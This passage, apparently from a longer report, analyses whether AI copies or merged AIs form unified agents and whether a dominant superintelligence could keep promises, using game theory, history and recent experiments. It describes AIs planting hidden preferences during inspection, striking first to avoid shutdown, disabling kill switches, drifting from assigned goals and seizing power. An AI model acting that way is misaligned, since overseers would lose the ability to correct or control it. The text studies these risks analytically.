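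Similar reasoning can also make copies fail together. Hofstadter describes a game in which twenty people each decide whether to press a button. Anyone who presses it gets $100. If nobody presses it, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. This is a stag hunt, and holding back is worthwhile only if each of the other nineteen is at least about 89 per cent likely to do the same. A player with a slight doubt realises that the others probably share it, which increases the doubt until pressing seems the only sensible choice. Hofstadter thought that clever players would reach this point sooner, and copies of one AI might all reach it at once.

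### Merging two AIs

AIs that start with different goals might become one agent by merging. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares them to two companies. If the companies trade, they have to bargain, enforce contracts and cope with incomplete information. If they merge, they avoid some of this but have to supervise managers and staff whose interests differ from the company's. Dai thinks AIs could merge in three steps without this supervision problem.

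1. They agree on a weighted average of their utility functions. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers.
2. They build a third AI that tries to maximise this average, and each checks the work.
3. They transfer all their information and property to the new AI.

Dai argues that checking a new AI while it is being built should be much easier than proving which program an existing AI is running, which AIs would have to do if they relied on reading each other's code. If so, any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton.

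A merger could also prevent either side from going back on a deal. Suppose that one AI would win a fight against another nine times in ten, but that fighting would harm both. They could instead roll a ten-sided die, with the weaker AI taking control on one of the ten numbers. But if the stronger AI lost the roll, it could fight anyway, which would cut the weaker one's chance of ending up in control from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. If both had handed everything over to a merged AI, neither would be left to start the fight.

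In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai replied to the economist Robin Hanson, who had suggested that people would be safe among much more capable robots if the robots kept the peace with us using the same laws they used among themselves. Dai argued that AIs that could merge wouldn't need laws among themselves. He also saw a conflict with safety, because an AI that lets people shut it down or change it may be unable to merge with one that doesn't, and might then lose out to AIs that coordinate better.

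One difficulty with Dai's procedure is that current AI systems don't have a utility function that anyone could copy out and average. Whatever goals a language model has are spread across its weights. Two models might still agree to train a successor on examples they both approve of, but that would be far less exact than averaging two utility functions, and the successor might learn something neither model would approve of.

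Inspection may also be harder than Dai expected. If the successor is another neural network, watching it being built doesn't show what it will do. One AI could plant a hidden preference, or hold back a copy of itself and some of its property. Dai points out that minds that can't merge could rewrite themselves to share a goal, while a trusted third party checks the changes. He adds that this process may stop when only two blocs are left, because there is then no third party.

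The AIs would also have to bargain over the weights. Suppose each unit of their joint resources produces either 1 unit of what Ann's AI wants or 2 units of what Ben's AI wants. With equal weights, the successor would spend everything on Ben's goal, but if Ann's goal had more than two thirds of the weight, it would spend everything on hers. "Equal weights" also has no definite meaning until the AIs agree on a scale for their utility functions, because Ann's AI could double every number in its function and still describe the same preferences. If each goal became less urgent as it came closer to being met, the successor would divide the resources between the goals, but the AIs would still have to agree on the proportions.

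AIs could merge partially. Two of them might pool their research budgets but keep their own weapons, or merge one project at a time as they got better at checking each other. Their ability to coordinate would then improve gradually, as it has for people, and a group of AIs might cooperate better than any government does today without becoming a single agent.

### How one system can divide

Copies of a model have the same weights but don't usually share memories. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses whether an AI mind belongs to each running copy or to the character they all display. It notes that simultaneous copies with the same character can hold contradictory beliefs. Suppose one copy has read a new report of cracks in a dam and another has read only last year's inspection. Both are trying to protect the town, but one empties the reservoir while the other fills it. They can resolve the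 conflict by exchanging reports, if they have time and each trusts what the other sends.

Copies of a superintelligence that are trained separately could come to disagree in ways that exchanging reports won't settle. For example, a copy that has learned from a bank's staff and one that has learned from a hospital's may weigh money against lives differently. A superintelligence that kept learning in thousands of places would have to decide how often to resynchronize its copies, and it would lose some of what they had learned each time.

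Delegation can also divide a system. A copy that creates a helper has to give it a task, which is usually narrower than the whole system's goal. A helper told to cut the electricity bill may switch off an experiment that the system needs. Checking on the helper and writing better instructions both take effort. Dai hoped a merger would remove the effort of supervision, but it would return unless every helper shared the whole of the system's goal.

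Even parts that all want the same thing and reason well can make inconsistent decisions if they vote. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives the example of three employees who own their company and have to decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. All three think they should buy it only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and each of them can bear the loss of pay.

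| | Serious danger? | Would the guard work? | Bearable loss? | Give up the rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First employee | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Second employee | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Third employee | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each employee is consistent, but the group accepts every reason for giving up the rise and unanimously refuses to do it. This is called the discursive dilemma. The group can either follow its votes on the reasons and do something that every member opposes, or follow its vote on the conclusion and contradict its own stated reasons. List and Pettit prove that no procedure, including majority voting, can guarantee a complete and consistent set of group judgements if it accepts every rational combination of individual views, gives each member equal influence and decides every question by the same rule.

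Three copies of an AI that had read different reports could vote as the employees did. If they pooled the reports first, they would probably agree, and the dilemma wouldn't arise. The system could also let one copy decide, or have the copies vote only on the reasons and work out the conclusion from them. Either method makes the system consistent by overriding what some or all of the copies think about a particular question. A superintelligence that had to act before its copies could share what they had read would need a rule like one of these.

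### How consistent are today's models?

Researchers have begun to measure whether a model has stable goals. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes. Larger models were less likely to prefer A to B and B to C but C to A, and the largest did this less than 1 per cent of the time. A single utility function also described the larger models' choices more accurately.

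Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, set a harder test. If a model prefers a new clinic to a new library, it should prefer a better clinic to the same library. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from worst to best, and had models choose between each version and 30 other outcomes. A model passed a comparison if it never became less likely to choose an outcome as that outcome improved. The table shows how often three versions of GPT-5.4 passed.

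| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 59% |

Reasoning before answering helped more than size did, and the largest model did worse than the middle one. The test is strict because one small dip in seven steps counts as a failure. Another model, GPT-5.5, helped decide which versions were better, so a model could sometimes fail just by disagreeing with GPT-5.5. Even so, the results suggest that consistency among a fixed set of choices may not extend to slightly different choices.

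A model may also have consistent preferences that don't affect the quality of its work. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted a utility function to the choices of seven models, and it predicted new choices with 94 per cent accuracy. They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals and other texts, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Judges compared the work a model did for an outcome it had ranked highly with the work it did for one it had ranked low, and preferred the former 51 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. When the models were told to try hard, judges preferred their work to work done without that instruction 77 per cent of the time. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, but they weren't simply ignoring the promise, because they wrote worse when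 the money would go to a harmful cause.

Copies of one model can be consistent in simple repeated choices. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026), researchers asked models to make the same risky decisions many times, with no memory of earlier trials, and most models' answers varied little from trial to trial.

Longer tasks gave less consistent results. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divided models' errors into two parts. Bias is the error in a model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. They measured incoherence as

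variance / (bias² + variance).

Incoherence can be scored from 0, for a model that gives the same wrong answer every time, to 1, for a model whose errors all come from inconsistency between attempts. In tests of science questions, programming and safety, the score rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones they were no more coherent, or less so. Averaging several answers reduced the inconsistency. However, a system that combines the views of its copies on connected questions can run into the discursive dilemma, in which the combined views contradict each other even though each copy's views are consistent.

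Hägele and colleagues expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But they mostly measured errors on tasks with known answers. A chess player who blunders at random still wants to win, so scattered errors don't show that a model lacks a stable goal. Hägele and colleagues also warn that if developers train a model for the wrong objective, consistent errors could make up most of its failures as it improves.

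Experiments on goal drift, which test whether an agent gradually departs from its assigned goal, come closer to measuring goals themselves. In *Technical Report* (2025), every agent tested drifted to some extent in long sessions that pushed it towards a competing goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models managing a simulated investment fund. The agents had to maximise profit while messages urged them to reduce emissions instead. All the newer models kept to the goal for 30 steps, but GPT-4o-mini didn't.

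The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the pressure on their own, drifted too. Of the models tested, only GPT-5.1 reliably resisted drift across versions of the experiment. In another version, the researchers changed an agent's assigned goal from profit to emissions halfway through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched to the new goal with extended reasoning but kept pursuing profit without it.

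A system that passes work from copy to copy could therefore spread one copy's mistake to others that wouldn't have made it themselves. Two copies with the same current instructions might also act differently because of what each did earlier. But each experiment used only five or ten runs per setting, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

Developers can make models more consistent, and *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) reports that they increasingly train for this directly, although models' characters still drift during long sessions. A superintelligence might go further and redesign itself if internal disagreements got in its way. That is some reason to expect it to be more unified than today's models, but it would first have to settle which of its conflicting goals to keep.

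### What would reveal unity?

A system may be more or less unified, and unified in some respects but not in others. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scale for how firmly an agent holds a goal. An agent scores 0 if it only reacts, 1 if it can restate a goal but is easily diverted, 3 if it keeps to the goal despite distractions, and 4 if it pursues the goal robustly in new contexts. But two copies of a system could both score 4 while working for rival owners, so researchers would also have to test how copies treat each other.

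| Observation | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| A copy gives up its own points whenever the other copies gain more | It cares about the total, not just its own share |
| Copies with different tasks and owners still make the same trade-offs | The goals come from the model more than from its instructions |
| Copies that disagree reach the same decision after exchanging information | They disagreed about facts, not goals |
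| Copies still agree after long periods of separate training | Their shared goals survive learning |
| A copy that takes over from one that has drifted returns to the original goal | Mistakes won't spread easily through the system |
| A copy's stated preferences predict how it spends effort and money | The preferences guide its actions |

Researchers could measure the first of these by varying how much a copy loses and how much the others gain. If a copy gives up 1 unit when another copy gains 3, but not when the other gains 2, it values each of the other's units at between a third and a half of one of its own.

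Good behaviour in such tests wouldn't be enough to show that the copies share a goal. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), capable systems with the wrong goals may behave well because it is useful to them. Copies with separate goals could similarly cooperate as long as each gained by it. The most informative tests would have a copy choose whether to cooperate when cooperating would leave it worse off, without letting it know that anyone was watching. They would also look inside the model for the goal.

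## Would a single superintelligence keep its promises and enforce norms?

A superintelligence might be able to commit to enforcing norms, but it still might not uphold them where people don't. We assume for now that it is a unitary agent, although this is far from certain. People often fail to uphold norms because they can't commit to enforcing them, but they also fail because they misjudge what others think, disagree about what a norm requires, or punish out of spite. The ability to commit might not fix these other problems, and a superintelligence that could commit to enforcing norms might not want to.

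This question combines two abilities, enforcing norms on others and binding oneself to promises, with the desire for the norms that people want. A superintelligence could have one of these without the others. For example, it could punish every thief on Earth and still break its own promises whenever it liked.

### Enforcing rules on everybody else

A single superintelligence cannot leave enforcement to others, but it will enforce norms only if people's gains matter to it. If it cared only about its own resources, it would ignore a theft between neighbours unless the theft reduced what it could collect from them.

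Even a willing enforcer can punish the wrong people. Suppose it watches a billion people, and one in 10,000 breaks a certain rule each year. It detects 99 per cent of the violators and wrongly accuses one innocent person in a thousand. Each year it would catch 99,000 violators and accuse about a million innocent people, so more than 90 per cent of the people it accuses would be innocent. To bring that share down to 1 per cent, it could wrongly accuse only about one innocent person in a million.

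A superintelligence would presumably gather more evidence before it punished anyone, but people would have more reason to deceive it. A false rumour in a village may convince only some neighbours, whereas a single enforcer's mistake could affect everyone who lives under it.

Rigid threats make deception more rewarding. Suppose the enforcer has committed to cutting off the power to any town with a forbidden laboratory. A hostile town could secretly build one in a neighboring town and then report it. If the enforcer investigates first, it can spare the victim, but guilty towns will claim that someone framed them. A better commitment than an automatic penalty would be a procedure that specifies what evidence the enforcer needs and lets the accused reply.

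Outside enforcement can also weaken a norm. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) found that when Israeli day-care centres began to fine parents who collected their children late, more parents came late, and they kept doing so after the centres dropped the fine. One explanation is that parents had felt they ought to be punctual, but came to see lateness as something they could buy. The fine was small, and a large enough one would surely have deterred lateness. But people follow a norm partly because they think they should. A superintelligence might get everyone to obey a rule while that belief faded, and people would then be less likely to keep the rule if the enforcement stopped.

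### A ruler nobody can punish

Binding itself is harder for such an enforcer. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that people could escape a war of all against all by authorising a sovereign to keep the peace. Because the subjects make this agreement only with one another, the sovereign can't break it. Hobbes also argued that sovereigns weren't subject to their own laws, since they could repeal them, and wrote that "he that is bound to himself only, is not bound". He accepted this because he thought almost any ruler was better than civil war.

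John Locke thought this a bad bargain. In *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), he compared people who would accept Hobbes's sovereign to someone who takes care to avoid polecats and foxes but thinks it safe to be "devoured by lions". A subject wronged by an absolute monarch has no judge to appeal to. Locke added that a person is much worse off under the arbitrary power of one man who commands 100,000 others than under that of 100,000 separate men.

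This can hurt the ruler too. Suppose lenders can earn a safe 5 per cent elsewhere and see a one-in-ten chance that the king will repay nothing. They will lend to him only at nearly 17 per cent. A king who intends to repay therefore pays about 12 percentage points more in interest because he has the power to default.

### England after 1688

English kings had this problem for much of the seventeenth century. They forced wealthy subjects to lend to them, and in 1672 Charles II stopped repaying many of his creditors. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argue that the Glorious Revolution of 1688, in which William and Mary replaced James II, made the Crown's promises credible. Parliament had helped remove a king, so it could plausibly threaten to remove another. It also agreed to higher taxes, which gave the Crown a more secure income and less reason to seize property.

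The Crown now needed Parliament's agreement to change the terms on which it borrowed. This mattered because, as PolicyEd's *Credible Commitments* explains, the same rules have very different economic effects when a sovereign can easily revise them than when it can't.

By North and Weingast's figures, government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, so lenders evidently trusted the new regime with far more money. The interest rate on the government's long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in 1693 to 3 per cent in 1739.

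The timing fits the argument less well. In *Constitutions and Commitment*, a later paper with the same main title, Sussman and Yafeh found that the risk premium on British government debt, the extra interest lenders demand because they might not be repaid, stayed high and even rose in the decades after 1688. During much of the eighteenth century, interest rates also moved with wars and political instability. The new constitution may still have helped, but it evidently didn't reassure lenders at once. They may have needed to see the government keep its promises for a generation.

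A dominant superintelligence would face neither of the constraints that North and Weingast describe. Nobody could remove it, and it might not need any income that an assembly could withhold. It could publish a constitution for itself, but it could revise it the next day.

### Bargains that fail when power shifts

An AI system's trouble with promises could begin before it became dominant. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why rational states ever fight, given that war destroys resources they could have divided. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) illustrate the puzzle with a war between people and AIs that would destroy 20 per cent of all resources. If each side has an even chance of winning, each can expect only 40 per cent from fighting, so both would prefer any split that gave each of them more.

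Fearon's main answers are that states hide their strength and resolve, and that they can't always commit to a bargain. The commitment problem is worst when power is shifting. Suppose that people and an AI share resources that produce 100 units a year for two years. A war would destroy a fifth of each year's output, and the winner would take the rest. People would have an 80 per cent chance of winning a war this year, but only a 5 per cent chance next year, because the AI will be stronger by then.

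| What happens | People get | The AI gets |
|---|---|---|
| War this year | 128 | 32 |
| A 70–30 split in both years | 140 | 60 |
| The best people can get by waiting, if neither side can commit | 124 | 76 |

Both sides prefer the 70–30 split to war. But next year the AI could expect 76 units from fighting, so it wouldn't settle for 30. Even if it gave people everything this year, they could get at most 24 next year. So people attack now, and the AI loses 28 units because it couldn't make them believe its promise to keep to the split.

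Salib and Goldstein also mention this danger, which is usually called the Thucydides trap after the historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of a rising Athens. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to countries and argues that one might attack a rival that was close to building superintelligence. In both cases, the party that will later be stronger would benefit from being able to make a binding commitment now.

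### Trading with an AI that people could still fight

Salib and Goldstein, a lawyer and a philosopher, have modelled such a conflict in more detail. The AI in their model has goals that people don't share. Under present law it is somebody's property, so its owner may shut it down or reprogram it, and the state will help. The AI therefore has reason to strike first, and people who realise this have reason to strike before it does. In the table, people's payoff is listed first.

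| | The AI attacks | The AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **People leave the AI alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Salib and Goldstein treat people as one player and the AI as another in a prisoner's dilemma where both sides attack. They assume that a successful attack is permanent, that attacking is easier than defending, and that a war between two attackers destroys the most. They acknowledge that other payoffs would make the game a stag hunt or chicken.

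Threatening the AI with legal penalties doesn't help in this model, because it already expects people to shut it down. A right not to be shut down does little better. Suppose exploiting an obedient AI is worth 5,000 to people, and they give it 1,500 of that as protections. The AI prefers 1,500 to the 1,000 it would get from war, and people prefer the remaining 3,500 to the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But if exploiting the AI were worth only 3,999, no transfer would satisfy both sides. And since every protection is at people's expense, the AI has reason to expect them to withdraw it.

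Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies can. People might offer an AI computing time in return for a vaccine. A court could enforce a small trade like this, but not a contract not to destroy each other, because no court would survive to enforce it. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth more than a successful attack, which is worth 5,000. The game becomes a stag hunt, in which both sides do best by trading as long as neither expects an attack.

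The figure of 1,667 doesn't account for the possibility that trade will end. Discounting the future can make trade worth less than a successful attack no matter how many trades are possible, though Salib and Goldstein say it would just mean that more trades were needed. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance after each trade that it was the last, the expected total from trade is only 3,000, however long the two sides are willing to continue. That chance has to be below about one in 1,667 for trade to be worth more than a successful attack. And since an AI that attacks later could keep what it has already earned, future trade has to be worth more than 5,000 at every point. A real economy with billions of trades might easily meet these conditions, but we can't conclude from the model that it would.

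The AI also has to keep wanting what people offer. Salib and Goldstein argue that this could last long after AIs became better than people at everything, because of comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour an AI can do 1,000 units of research or repair 10 servers, while a person can do 1 unit of research or repair 1 server. In the time the AI takes to repair a server, it could do 100 units of research, so it gains by giving a person 2 units of research in exchange for the repair. The argument fails if the energy and land that keep the person alive for that hour would let the AI do more than 98 extra units of research. Salib and Goldstein accept that limits on such resources could make people's work worth less to the AI than the resources they use.

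They limit their proposal to AIs of "moderate power", which can threaten people but would risk serious losses in a war. They concede that rights would make no difference to an AI that could win easily and had no use for trade. They also want to bar AIs that have rights from improving themselves without human oversight, since a moderately powerful AI could otherwise use its earnings to escape the incentives that keep it peaceful. The proposal therefore manages the period before anyone could dominate, but it doesn't solve the sovereign's problem.

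### When people can't fight back

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, considers AIs that are too strong to fight. His AI doesn't care about people and wants to make paperclips. It needs zinc that people produce, which it can buy or steal. Thompson starts with people who can punish theft, then weakens their position step by step.

| People's position | What restrains the AI | What people get |
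|---|---|---|
| They can punish theft, and would rather do so than tolerate it | The threat of sanctions | Fair payment |
| They can't punish, but can move production to a rival AI | The loss of future zinc | They lose some of what they make |
| They can't punish or leave | Robbed people produce less later | They pay a heavy tax |
| The AI will deal with them only once | People produce only enough to live on unless it pays in advance | Payment, if the AI is patient enough |

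Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't impose credible sanctions, they can't leave, and the AI cares little about the future. He expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it could keep backups of itself and might exist for a very long time.

Suppose the AI can either take everything people have, which yields 10 units this year and 2 in every later year, or tax them, which yields 4 every year. If it can't replace people, it does better to tax them when it values a unit next year at more than 75 per cent of a unit now. But suppose it could also spend 30 units on machines that would take over people's land and yield 6 units a year from next year. It would then do better to take everything and build the machines if it valued a unit next year at more than about 92 per cent of a unit now. Patience protects people in Thompson's model only because he leaves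 out this kind of investment.

Thompson again uses comparative advantage to explain why an AI might want people's output even if it could make zinc better itself. The threat to produce almost nothing also assumes that the AI can't force people to work. Avoiding the worst outcome is a low standard. Thompson acknowledges that his third situation includes slavery, and argues only that a patient owner would keep its slaves healthy and productive.

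Thompson suggests that a dominant AI might choose to limit its own power. If people who fear confiscation produce 10 units of zinc and the AI takes 4, but they would produce 30 under a guaranteed tax of 20 per cent, the guarantee raises the AI's income from 4 to 6. Rulers have limited their own powers for this reason. But people will produce the extra zinc only if they believe the guarantee, and Thompson doesn't explain how an AI that nobody could punish would convince them.

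### What might make its promises believable

An AI might let people inspect its design, whereas no one can inspect a king's mind. The difficulties described earlier, such as unreadable weights, hidden copies and changes made after an inspection, would be worse with a superintelligence, because it would know more than its inspectors. Inspection would be most useful before the system became dominant, while its developers could still refuse to run it.

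People might also keep some power to punish a superintelligence. Salib and Goldstein suggest a device that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which would matter more to AIs than to people. But a system clever enough to dominate the world might well disable the device first, and a false alarm would do great damage.

The AI might also keep its promises because it values doing so in itself. Salib and Goldstein cite a related proposal, by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, to train AIs to obey the law out of internal motivation. If breaking a promise would gain an AI 50 units but it counted the breach itself as a loss of 100, it would keep the promise even with nobody watching. It would also have a reason to preserve this value, since it could predict that a version of itself without the value would break promises.

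This is the most promising answer to Hobbes, because it doesn't need a judge above the sovereign. But people would still have to find out whether the AI really has the value. The weight the AI gives to its word also matters. If it counted breaking a promise as a loss of 100, that wouldn't stop it from breaking one to gain 1,000. If it counted the loss as unlimited, it would keep even promises it had made by mistake or been tricked into making. It might also keep the letter of a promise while defeating its purpose.

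Reputation gives a single superintelligence less reason to keep its promises. With no rivals, it would need only people's trust, and it may be able to do without their cooperation. It might still worry about powers it could meet in future, such as another civilisation's AI. Suppose breaking a promise to people would gain it 100 units now but lose it 10,000 if such a power found out and shunned it. A chance of more than 1 per cent that this would happen would be enough to deter it. But the other power would have to learn about the broken promise and care about it, and it might care only about how the AI treated equals.

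If the AI kept its promises when it was weaker, that would also be poor evidence that it will keep them later, since any AI has reason to keep its promises while people can still shut it down.

### Whose norms would it enforce?

The ability to commit is useful for almost any goal. The same cameras, penalties and unbreakable promises could stop people from releasing a deadly virus or from criticising the enforcer. A superintelligence with bad goals would do more harm if it were reliable, because it would not lose interest or make exceptions.

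Even a superintelligence that wanted to serve people would have to decide which people's norms to enforce. Most people agree that murder is wrong, but they disagree about blasphemy, inheritance and what one generation owes the next. Being able to commit to its choice would make that choice last longer, but would not settle these disagreements.

Norms also improve partly because people break them. Americans who helped slaves escape in the 1850s broke a federal law, and a perfect enforcer of that law would have sent every fugitive back. An enforcer could avoid this kind of harm by letting people revise the rules, but it would then have to commit to accepting changes it disagreed with.

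### Strong enforcement or many hands

The strongest case for a powerful central enforcer comes from Bostrom's essay *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far, humanity has drawn mostly useful balls and a few dangerous but manageable ones. It may one day draw a black ball, a technology that by default destroys any civilisation that discovers it. One of his examples is a way for anyone to make a nuclear weapon from simple materials.

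In such a world, a few people with unusual motives would be enough to cause disaster. If one person in a million would destroy a city given the chance, about 8,000 of the world's eight billion people would do so. If police stopped 99 per cent of them, 80 cities would still be destroyed, and if they stopped 99.9 per cent, 8 would be. Bostrom argues that a world with such technologies would need extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. He doesn't claim to know that any such technology is possible, and he recognises that the same powers could support a tyranny.

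People's failure to coordinate can also protect them. A dictator who wants to carry out a massacre needs soldiers, drivers and clerks, and any of them may refuse. If a plan needs 100 people and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that they all comply is less than 1 per cent. In Leipzig on 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched against the East German government, and the security forces that had gathered to stop them held back. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that AI could remove this protection by doing the work of the people whose help a ruler now needs. Anthropic tries to preserve it by asking Claude, in Claude's constitution, to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

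The protection is real but unreliable, because people's refusals aren't independent. *Ordinary Men* (1992), by the historian Christopher Browning, describes a German police battalion that massacred Jews in Poland in 1942. Before the massacre, the commander let men who didn't feel up to it step out, and about a dozen of nearly 500 did so at first. Tyrants also benefit when their subjects can't coordinate, since each person who would like to resist waits for others to begin. Dispersed power therefore makes it harder both to commit large crimes and to resist them.

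Because a unitary superintelligence would act as one, it would not free-ride on its own enforcement, but it could also commit a great wrong by a single decision, with no clerk or soldier able to refuse. Whether people would be safer with such an enforcer depends on how likely it is to have disastrous goals and how likely civilisation is to be destroyed without it. If civilisation without a central enforcer had a 10 per cent chance of being destroyed by a black ball, and a superintelligent enforcer had a 20 per cent chance of having equally disastrous goals, people would be safer without the enforcer, even if it stopped every black ball. Nobody has good estimates of either probability.

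One compromise would be an enforcer with a narrow job, such as stopping anyone from making pathogens that could cause a pandemic, while people kept control of everything else. But an enforcer strong enough to stop every laboratory and government on Earth could also stop people from changing its instructions. People would have to trust it to keep to its job, which raises Locke's question of who would judge it if it didn't.
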